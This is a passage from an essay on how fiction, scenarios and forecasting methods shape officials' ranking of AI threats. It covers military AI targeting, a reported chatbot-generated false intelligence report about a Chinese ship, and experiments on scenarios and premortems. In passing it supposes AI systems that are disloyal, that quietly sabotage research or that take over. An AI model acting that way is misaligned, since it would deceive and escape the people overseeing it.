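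Neither side gave much attention to the possibility of a long war between two states in which pilots flew most of the drones, which is what happened. Scharre's forecasts about terrorists were more accurate than the film's plot, but the film gave a better idea of how cheap and common the weapons would become.

### Software that recommends targets

The film *Slaughterbots* is about weapons that attack people without an officer approving the targets. In practice, armies have kept that officer and added software that suggests whom to attack.

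In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published an account of a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. By their account, officers spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the software was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

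If the officers' figures are right, checking the whole list would take 37,000 × 20 seconds, or about 206 hours. One officer could do it in roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would be wrong. Judging by Lavender, Russell's argument about scale applies to the choice of victims even when a human approves each one, although aircraft and bombs still limit the number of strikes.

The United States reportedly used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time in its 2026 war with Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes an investigation into a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February that killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an analyst's note had gone unread and that computer systems had not shared information. Three US senators later cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied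 on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, which appears to be the same attack. The reported causes differ, and either error could have occurred without AI. But attacking thousands of targets quickly leaves less time to find an analyst's note about any one of them.

A person who checks the software's work may also check less and less. Defense One (2026) cites researchers at the Wharton business school who found that people using language models spent less time scrutinising the answers and relied on them even when they knew the answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The research did not cover officers choosing targets, who have training and legal duties that most users lack but also work under more time pressure.

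### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false.

Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the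 operation.

CNN relied on four unnamed sources, two of whom described the preparations to board. It could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that Central Command, which is responsible for the region, did not immediately comment. The account is detailed enough to take seriously, but the claim that the intelligence report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion.

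An earlier case suggests some caution about that opinion. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea while diplomats argued, until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. American intelligence had made nearly the same mistake without a chatbot, and it caused lasting resentment in Beijing. In 2026 events moved much faster, and boarding a ship by force is riskier than arranging an inspection.

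The 2026 report was, in effect, an invented story that reached officials without a label like the stamp on the CIA Red Cell's memos. The chatbot's error arrived in the format of an ordinary report, which apparently made it look reliable. CNN found that American military and intelligence bodies use different AI systems and have no single standard for checking the systems' output.

The incident would also pass most tests that campaigners have proposed for autonomous weapons, because people asked the question, circulated the report, prepared the interception and cancelled it. Among the films, the Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation* came closest to showing this danger, because its officers accept a machine's advice with little argument. But its machines are part of the nuclear command system, whereas the error in 2026 came from one analyst's desk. The Arms Control Association's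 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information, and calls on governments to examine the systems around nuclear command as well as the command system itself.

### Whether talk of extinction hid the incident

Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026), arguing that doomsday stories drew attention away from the ship. In the weeks before CNN's report, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, a colleague had put the chance of that above 10%, and legislators were discussing an emergency "kill switch" and a halt to AI development. Biddle wrote that the industry, politicians and the press were "transfixed" by rogue AI, while few people asked whether the Department of Defense might end humanity.

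Biddle's best point is that accounts of how a language model would exterminate people remain vague, whereas the ship incident involved an analyst, a false report and aircraft in the air. But Biddle also claims that the incident "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". That would have required China to resist, the fighting to spread and become nuclear, and the nuclear war to kill everyone, and these steps are as speculative as the ones Biddle criticises.

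The evidence that people ignored the incident is weak. Biddle's column appeared on 28 September, under a headline saying that no one seemed to care. Six days earlier, IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) had reported that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, senior Democrats on the committees for intelligence, the armed forces and defence spending, wanted inspectors general to investigate the incident along with the Minab strike. In their letter, they also asked whether other failures had gone undisclosed and complained that the Pentagon had harassed an AI company that was reluctant to let its products make fully autonomous attacks. At least these three senators were concerned about both killer robots and bad intelligence.

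The AFP report in The Straits Times ends with the Anthropic resignation and the odds of extinction, and gives no further detail on the ship. Those topics may have crowded out the ship in this article, or the alarm over AI may have been why foreign editors wanted the story. Biddle would need to show that similar military near-misses received more attention when fewer people were talking about extinction. The war and the approaching midterm elections were also competing for space.

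A narrower version of Biddle's complaint holds up better. Neither a kill switch for an AI that escapes human control nor a ban on building more powerful models would have done anything about an analyst who trusted a chatbot. Doomsday stories may therefore have influenced which remedies legislators considered, even if legislators also heard about the ship.

### What happened to the public's concern

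*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of whether warnings of catastrophe draw the public's attention away from present harms. It reports three online experiments, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

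The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought were more likely than a catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual cutoff. The correction was needed because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce the drop, but it had no British participants, while half of those in the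 second were British, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

The study is good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias and lost jobs, but *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking it as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants rated each danger separately and could give all of them ten out of ten, whereas a minister with one budget can't give every danger top priority. Reading five headlines is also weaker exposure than watching a film or reading a long scenario.

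Another study suggests that extinction competes poorly for the public's attention anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raised concern more than extinction did. They think people avoid thoughts of death and cannot see themselves in a story about the whole species. They work partly for campaigners who want to mobilise the public, so they had a practical reason to want an accurate answer. However, a test of messages cannot show what people still care about a year later.

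### Officials' agendas and budgets

*Big bang, low bar* notes that the risk of human extinction from AI came up in the White House, in Downing Street and in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023, before Britain held its AI Safety Summit that November. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the survey experiments don't show how such attention affects funding, expertise and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

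Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked at policy up to 2024 and found little evidence that concern about existential risk had drawn attention away from AI's present harms. President Biden's order on AI dealt with present harms as well as dangerous models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophes from the largest models. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which warns about extinction from AI. The veto is also weak evidence, because a failed bill can't show whether passing it would have displaced action on present harms. California's 2025 laws are better evidence, because that autumn Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and, two weeks later, one on chatbots that act as companions, including to children.

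Swoboda and colleagues concede some real trade-offs. Removing biased or toxic material from training data may do little about a disloyal AI, so a regulator with few staff has to decide which problem to work on first.

Britain's spending looks more like crowding out. The government committed £100 million to what became its AI Safety Institute, which tests the most advanced models, and in February 2024 it announced £10 million to help existing regulators deal with AI. A year later it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a clear decision to rank those issues below other dangers.

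The reasons for it are less clear. The regulators already had their own budgets, and nobody has shown that the £100 million would otherwise have gone to them. The government's announced priorities for the renamed institute included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. The change came the same week as JD Vance's speech in Paris dismissing worries about safety. Politics probably explains more of it than any story about extinction.

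Experts who rank AI risks do put the dramatic ones near the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three kinds of harm, out of 24, that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, about twice the 12.5% expected from random choices. Relying too heavily on AI, the category that best fits the ship incident, came eighth, but only twentieth for severity as rated by specialists in each risk. The wider group therefore worried more about this undramatic danger than the specialists did, the opposite of what we would expect if dramatic risks had drawn attention away from it.

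Some experts have nevertheless noticed that good stories attract attention in their own discussions. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), one interviewee said that books on superintelligence contain "wonderful stories" that make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. There is little evidence on whether stories affect officials in the same way. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023, which can show whether their opinions changed but not whether stories caused the change.

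If killer-robot stories drew attention away from other military uses of AI, they most plausibly did so in diplomacy. Since 2014 the talks in Geneva have concentrated on weapons that select their own targets, while armies in Gaza and Iran reportedly came to rely on software that selects targets for human operators. But campaigners shaped the Geneva agenda more than films did, and governments could discuss targeting software elsewhere. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views but did not start negotiations on a treaty.

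## What experiments show about imagining scenarios, and which procedures help

News coverage and budgets are rough evidence of how stories change the ranking of threats, because so much else changes at the same time. In a laboratory, psychologists can change the story and keep other conditions the same. Since the 1970s, they have asked some people to imagine an event, or given them a detailed description of it, and compared their estimates of its likelihood with those of a control group. Most participants were students, and few of the events resembled a war or a disloyal AI, so the experiments are better evidence of how people in general judge stories than of how ministers do.

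### When a detailed crisis seems likelier than the crisis alone

In every future where A and B both happen, B happens, so

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. People who judge the more detailed story more probable commit the conjunction fallacy, and much of the evidence for this error comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%, more than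 three times as high.

Other questions produced smaller gaps. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% drop in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that this gap was smaller because anyone who pictures Americans using much less oil will think of a price rise unprompted. If they are right, a scenario raises estimates most when it supplies a cause that readers would not have thought of.

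A crime story had the same effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Part of a thriller writer's job is to find motives like this one, which explain the event and are not obvious in advance.

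It is less clear what the Istanbul result proves. No forecaster saw both versions, so no individual broke the rule, even though the two averages cannot both be right. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a believable route to a rupture that the others had overlooked. In that case, the scenario corrected a failure of imagination in the group that saw only the rupture. Tversky and Kahneman thought instead that people found it easier to judge how likely a rupture would be after an invasion, and that this high estimate pulled up their estimate for the whole story. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't show which group was closer, because both put the odds below 1%.

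Simpler problems show that at least part of the effect is error. In one, 58% of a group of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. They could compare the two statements on the page, and the mention of age told them nothing new about the man. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, the share who made the error fell to 29%, so the link between age and heart attacks had misled many of them. Scenario writers try to provide such links between events.

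The wording of the question also matters. When students estimated percentages in the same kind of health survey, 65% gave the combination a higher figure. When the question was how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only about a quarter did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many such biases disappear when people work with frequencies. The economist Jason Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy with Gigerenzer's approach but much less with the attempt to discredit the original findings. A ministry could ask its staff to picture 100 futures and count those in which a threat arrives. This costs nothing, but people find it harder to imagine 100 futures than 100 men.

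Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also warned against treating fiction as evidence, recommends a cruder remedy in *Burdensome Details*. He thinks the word "and" should alarm forecasters and lead them to cut their estimate by a factor of at least four. A factor of four would have reduced the Istanbul figure from 0.47% to about 0.12%, just below the estimate for the rupture alone. But a fixed penalty is arbitrary, since the oil estimate needed cutting by less than half. Yudkowsky also suggests that the forecasters should have thought about why relations might break down, which in effect means writing some scenarios of their own.

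### What imagining an event does to its probability

Before the 1976 American election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine its result. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. The exercise gave them no new information about either candidate, and it cannot have improved both groups' judgment because it pushed them in opposite directions. Earlier researchers thought such effects arose because people who explain an event build a chain of causes for it. Carroll argued that no such chain is needed, because people judge an event to be likely when it comes easily to mind.

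If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, trying to imagine a hard-to-picture event should make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in 1985 by describing an invented disease to students. Some students read about familiar symptoms such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about obscure ones such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading about the symptoms, imagining the familiar ones made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, and imagining the obscure ones made them think it less likely.

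This result matters for dangers that people have no familiar picture of. An official can easily imagine a drone attack, but one who tries to imagine an AI system quietly sabotaging research may fail and conclude that it won't happen. A vague or badly written scenario could therefore be worse than none. This is one of the better arguments for hiring good writers, but it also means that some of the difference officials see between two threats may come from how well each scenario was written.

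Imagining can also change what people do. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, householders who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe later than householders who only heard about its benefits. Subscribing cost money, but it was a small decision that the householders made alone.

Imagination can improve judgment when people combine it with facts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues ran a study with 735 Americans, some of whom imagined a scenario involving the virus (paper cited in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*). Participants then estimated how likely infection was in their area and learned the true figure. People corrected their beliefs most when the figure surprised them, and those who had imagined the scenario beforehand learned more from the surprise.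 The effects lasted for one to three weeks. The imagining helped because a true figure came straight after it, and a minister who reads *AI 2027* has no such figure for the risk of an AI takeover.

### Experts who wrote scenarios

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had collected political forecasts from experts for some twenty years, tested scenario exercises on them for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Consultants sell such exercises as a cure for overconfidence. Tetlock asked the experts to imagine different ways that Canada might break up and different futures for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts became less accurate because they had raised their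 estimates for events that did not happen.

Imagining scenarios had the most effect on the experts who were most open to new ideas. Tetlock called people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who apply one big theory "hedgehogs", and the foxes were usually the better forecasters. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, when events surprised the foxes they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for the hedgehogs. But foxes who specialised in Canada or Japan also changed their minds most in response to futures they had merely imagined. Open-minded specialists may therefore be the people most likely to believe the scenarios a ministry asks them to write.

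Forecasters can make the estimates add up to 100% by dividing each one by 1.58, which turns 30% into 19%. The ranking stays the same, though, and could be wrong, because the most vivid scenarios may have gained more than the others. The correction also works only within one set of outcomes. If a ministry writes scenarios about autonomous weapons and none about failures in its own computer systems, its estimates for the weapons may rise, and the correction will not lower them.

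A later experiment, which Tetlock helped to run, produced results more favourable to scenarios. It was part of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, in which five university groups competed to predict world events. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*) randomly assigned their group's forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. In the first year, 1,593 people, working alone or in teams, gave probabilities on the group's website for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012.

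Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for each possible outcome. A forecaster who says an event is 90% likely scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. These are average first-year scores, grouped by when people made their forecasts while a question was open.

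| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, scenario training | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, scenario training | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Across all the questions, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training by a smaller but statistically significant margin. Scenario training seems to have helped teams most in the first week, when people knew little about a question. By the last week, teams with scenario training scored slightly worse than untrained teams, though such small differences may be noise. Working in a team mattered more than either kind of training.

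Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to consider more possible futures, but also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the error Tetlock's experts had made over Canada. The experiment therefore supports combining scenarios with checks on probabilities. It offers little support for Red Team Défense or *Ghost Fleet*, because the training did not involve reading a gripping story. The questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, and the group dropped scenario training in the second year, so the tournament did not test it again.

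For *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (2019), Wicke, Dhami and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students in December 2015 to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write down what might follow within six months. A few weeks later, Turkey made such a decision. The researchers rated more than half of the scenarios as high quality on tests such as coherence and plausibility. Although the students had not been told to make forecasts, their first scenarios contained up to 17 forecasts each, and on average 45% of these came true.

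It is hard to know whether 45% is good, because the students gave no probabilities and nobody else made predictions for comparison. Some of the students' predictions were also vague, such as one that the ban "might affect unemployment rate". But the study shows that researchers can check a scenario line by line within months, and that coherent, plausible scenarios can still contain more wrong predictions than right ones.

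### Explaining a failure that has not happened

In a premortem, members of a team assume that their plan has already failed and write down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in 2007, cited one experiment in support of it, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington in 1989. According to Collins, in *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein reported this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but the researchers had counted the reasons without assessing their quality.

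The benefit seems to come from the certainty. University of Colorado's *Hindsight may be 2020 people feel more strongly about future* (2025) describes a review that identifies uncertainty as one of the basic ways people experience the future differently from the past. A scenario written as history, like the Citrini memo set in 2028 or *AI 2027*, removes that uncertainty. This should help readers think of causes, but it also makes the scenario a poor way to estimate how likely the outcome is.

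Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins later tested the method by giving 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Assuming that the plan had failed lowered the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students assess a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Neither study shows that the students became more accurate, because nobody carried out the plans to see if they worked. Carroll's students also became more confident of whatever they had imagined.

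The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, which Collins also describes. Daniel Gallop and colleagues put them in teams of four to six and gave them a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The plan was based on a real project that had run into unforeseen problems. Half of the teams brainstormed and the others held a premortem, each for 45 minutes. Senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes, and were more likely to identify the problems that had affected the real project.

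That is close to what the 9/11 Commission wanted from imagination. Users of premortems report similar benefits. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and concluded that they were a much more efficient way to find risks. EFCOG was recommending the practice, so its review is weaker evidence than the torpedo experiment. Teams of Army cadets who used premortems in timed field exercises committed fewer fouls and needed no extra planning time.

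A premortem can also distort people's judgment about causes. Gandhi (2021) found that people who imagined their own failure became less overconfident but blamed the failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. Officials who imagine a successful attack might similarly blame a brilliant enemy when a mistake in their own ministry, such as leaving a report unread, is the likelier cause. The organiser could ask for at least one cause inside the ministry, though nobody seems to have tested whether this works on officials.

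All of these experiments start with an existing plan. They therefore support the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny and UNIDIR's workshops, which also test an existing policy or legal rule against a story, but they provide no evidence for using a premortem to decide which threats deserve a plan.

### One story and a whole class of stories

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the steps before it. Every step sounds likely, but the probability of the whole story is

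0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about one chance in nine.

Now suppose a threat can arrive in twenty mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of only 0.01. The probability that it arrives in one of them is

20 × 0.01 = 0.20

Detail should lower a reader's belief in a particular story, but not their concern about the class of threats it belongs to. An official who reads all twenty stories and correctly judges each one far-fetched would still be wrong to ignore the threat, which has a one-in-five chance of occurring.

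There is good evidence that people tend both to overrate the story in front of them, as critics of scenarios argue, and to underrate the stories nobody has told them, as supporters argue. Tversky and Kahneman noted that judging by scenarios favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, over an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. When they removed several main branches, the probability of "all other problems" should have risen to nearly half, but people put it at about 14%.

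Real scenarios overlap, so the probability of the class lies between that of its likeliest scenario and the sum of all their probabilities, which in this example means between 0.01 and 0.20. If all twenty begin with spies stealing an AI model, and the probability of a theft is 0.05, the probability of the class cannot exceed 0.05.

Steps that many stories share also show officials where to act. Suppose the twenty stories are separate, as before, and twelve depend on a theft. Better security that made theft impossible would cut the probability of the threat from 0.20 to 0.08, unless thieves who failed found another route. An official can see that this security is worth paying for without believing any of the twelve stories. Officials can't learn this from a single vivid story, because every step in it looks equally necessary.

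The same reasoning applies to the dispute over *Slaughterbots*. If each of the four assumptions that Paul Scharre attacked had an even chance of holding given the others, the film's plot would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening. It was reasonable for Scharre to find that plot unlikely and for the film's makers to worry about the whole class of drone attacks, since small armed drones could kill many civilians in other ways, as they later did in Kherson.

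A new story should usually change an official's estimate of an event's probability very little. If the official had already allowed 0.05 for routes nobody had thought of, and the new story describes a route with a probability of 0.01, the official should take the 0.01 out of that allowance and leave the total unchanged. If the official had allowed nothing, the total should rise by 0.01. Only a story that reveals a likely route the official had overlooked justifies a large change. The forecasters in Istanbul may have thought Poland was such a route.

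### Writing the scenarios and rating them

The experiments give good reason to have different people write scenarios and estimate their likelihood. Carroll's students and Tetlock's experts did both, and their estimates moved towards what they had imagined. Intelligence agencies already separate the two tasks to some extent. Wicke and colleagues cite a review of 75 analysts' techniques, in which those mainly meant for writing scenarios differed from those mainly meant for forecasting. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) also describes scenario writing and forecasting as two approaches, and quotes the futurist Herman Kahn's term for what scenarios provide, "ersatz experience". No experiment described here compared writers who rated their own scenarios with independent raters, so the benefit of separating the tasks is a reasonable inference that has not been tested directly.

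A persuasive story can still bias independent raters. A ministry could copy the Istanbul experiment by giving half of its raters the bare event, such as an attack that closes the country's banks for a day, and the other half the full scenario. The difference between the two groups' average estimates would measure the effect of the added detail. With a dozen raters the result would be very rough, but a ministry that did this for every scenario would learn within a few years whether its stories usually raised estimates, and by how much.

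Dull scenarios would help to balance the dramatic ones that clients usually commission. A set about AI and banking might include an attack that fails, a software fault with no attacker, and a decade in which nothing much happens. Mellers and colleagues list considering contradictory evidence among the promising ways to improve estimates, and they warned their forecasters against overpredicting change. But adding scenarios can also distort forecasts. In Tetlock's exercise, more scenarios raised the total of people's probabilities to 158%. Wicke and colleagues cite a "scenario-dilution effect", in which a second scenario pushes people's forecasts too far in the opposite direction, so a reassuring story could make officials complacent. The raters should have to make their probabilities add up to 100%, with a line for outcomes nobody has described. Nobody seems to have tested whether dull scenarios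 improve a government's ranking of threats.

Raters should write down a numerical probability before they read a scenario and another afterwards. The first stops them from believing later that they had always been worried. The intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal has objected that numbers suggest a precision that does not exist. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this objection in *Value of precision*, using hundreds of thousands of forecasts from the same series of tournaments. When they rounded the forecasts to match the vaguer phrases that analysts use, such as "likely", the forecasts became less accurate. That is good evidence for using numbers on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Comparing a rater's two probabilities shows only how much the scenario changed their estimate. Both must later be scored against the outcome to show whether the change was in the right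 direction.

Secrecy makes such records hard to keep. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) ran premortems inside the American government quietly, in a trusted group and "without a written record". They feared that the results might leak and weaken support for a strategy, and that some participants would use the exercise to water it down. Their caution probably makes people more candid, but it leaves no record to score. A ministry might keep the numbers and discard the names, which would protect individuals but not the strategy.

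### Indicators, scores and sponsors

The next step is to name indicators, the warning signs that the US Army's threatcasting workshops call "flags". In 2020, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed that planners turn each scenario into a cluster of short-term questions, and use forecasters' answers to see which future is approaching. For a scenario in which spies steal an AI model, the questions might be whether any company will report such a theft this year, or whether a government will charge anyone with one. Short-term forecasting is a tested method, but the proposal also relies on the untested assumption that the early steps of a story reveal much about its ending. An enemy who reaches the same end by another route may trigger none of the indicators.

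Scoring is the best-tested of these procedures for events that resolve quickly. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes tournaments as competitions on equal terms that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which subjects. A government could enter its scenario writers in one against its ordinary analysts. Skill also lasted in the tournament that Mellers and colleagues describe. They put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into teams together, and these "superforecasters" beat everyone else by a wide margin in the second year.

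Rare threats are much harder to score. Suppose one official gives an attack a 1% chance within ten years, another gives it 5%, and nothing happens. Their Brier scores are 0.0002 and 0.005, a difference too small to show who judged better. If the attack does happen, they score 1.96 and 1.81, both close to the worst possible score of 2. It would take many such forecasts to show which official is the better forecaster, which is another reason to score the indicators along the way.

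Forecasts can be scored decades later if someone keeps the records. In *Long range subjective probability*, Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts about national borders and nuclear weapons that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be fully resolved until 2022. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects with long histories to give the experts a fair chance, whereas advanced AI is new and changes quickly.

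Scoring forecasts can also correct people who are too calm. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and AI specialists to forecast AI progress. Its scoring of the questions resolved by 2025 showed that both groups had underestimated the pace on several tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard years earlier than most of them expected. A ministry that trusted sober forecasters and discounted every dramatic AI scenario would have made the same mistake.

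Readers should know who paid for a scenario and who chose its subject, though disclosure may do less than people expect. In an experiment published by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in 2005, advisers helped other people guess the value of coins in a jar, and some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with scenarios. A ministry would be safer commissioning stories about the same threat from two sponsors with opposite interests, such as an AI company and a bank that would have to pay for the damage.
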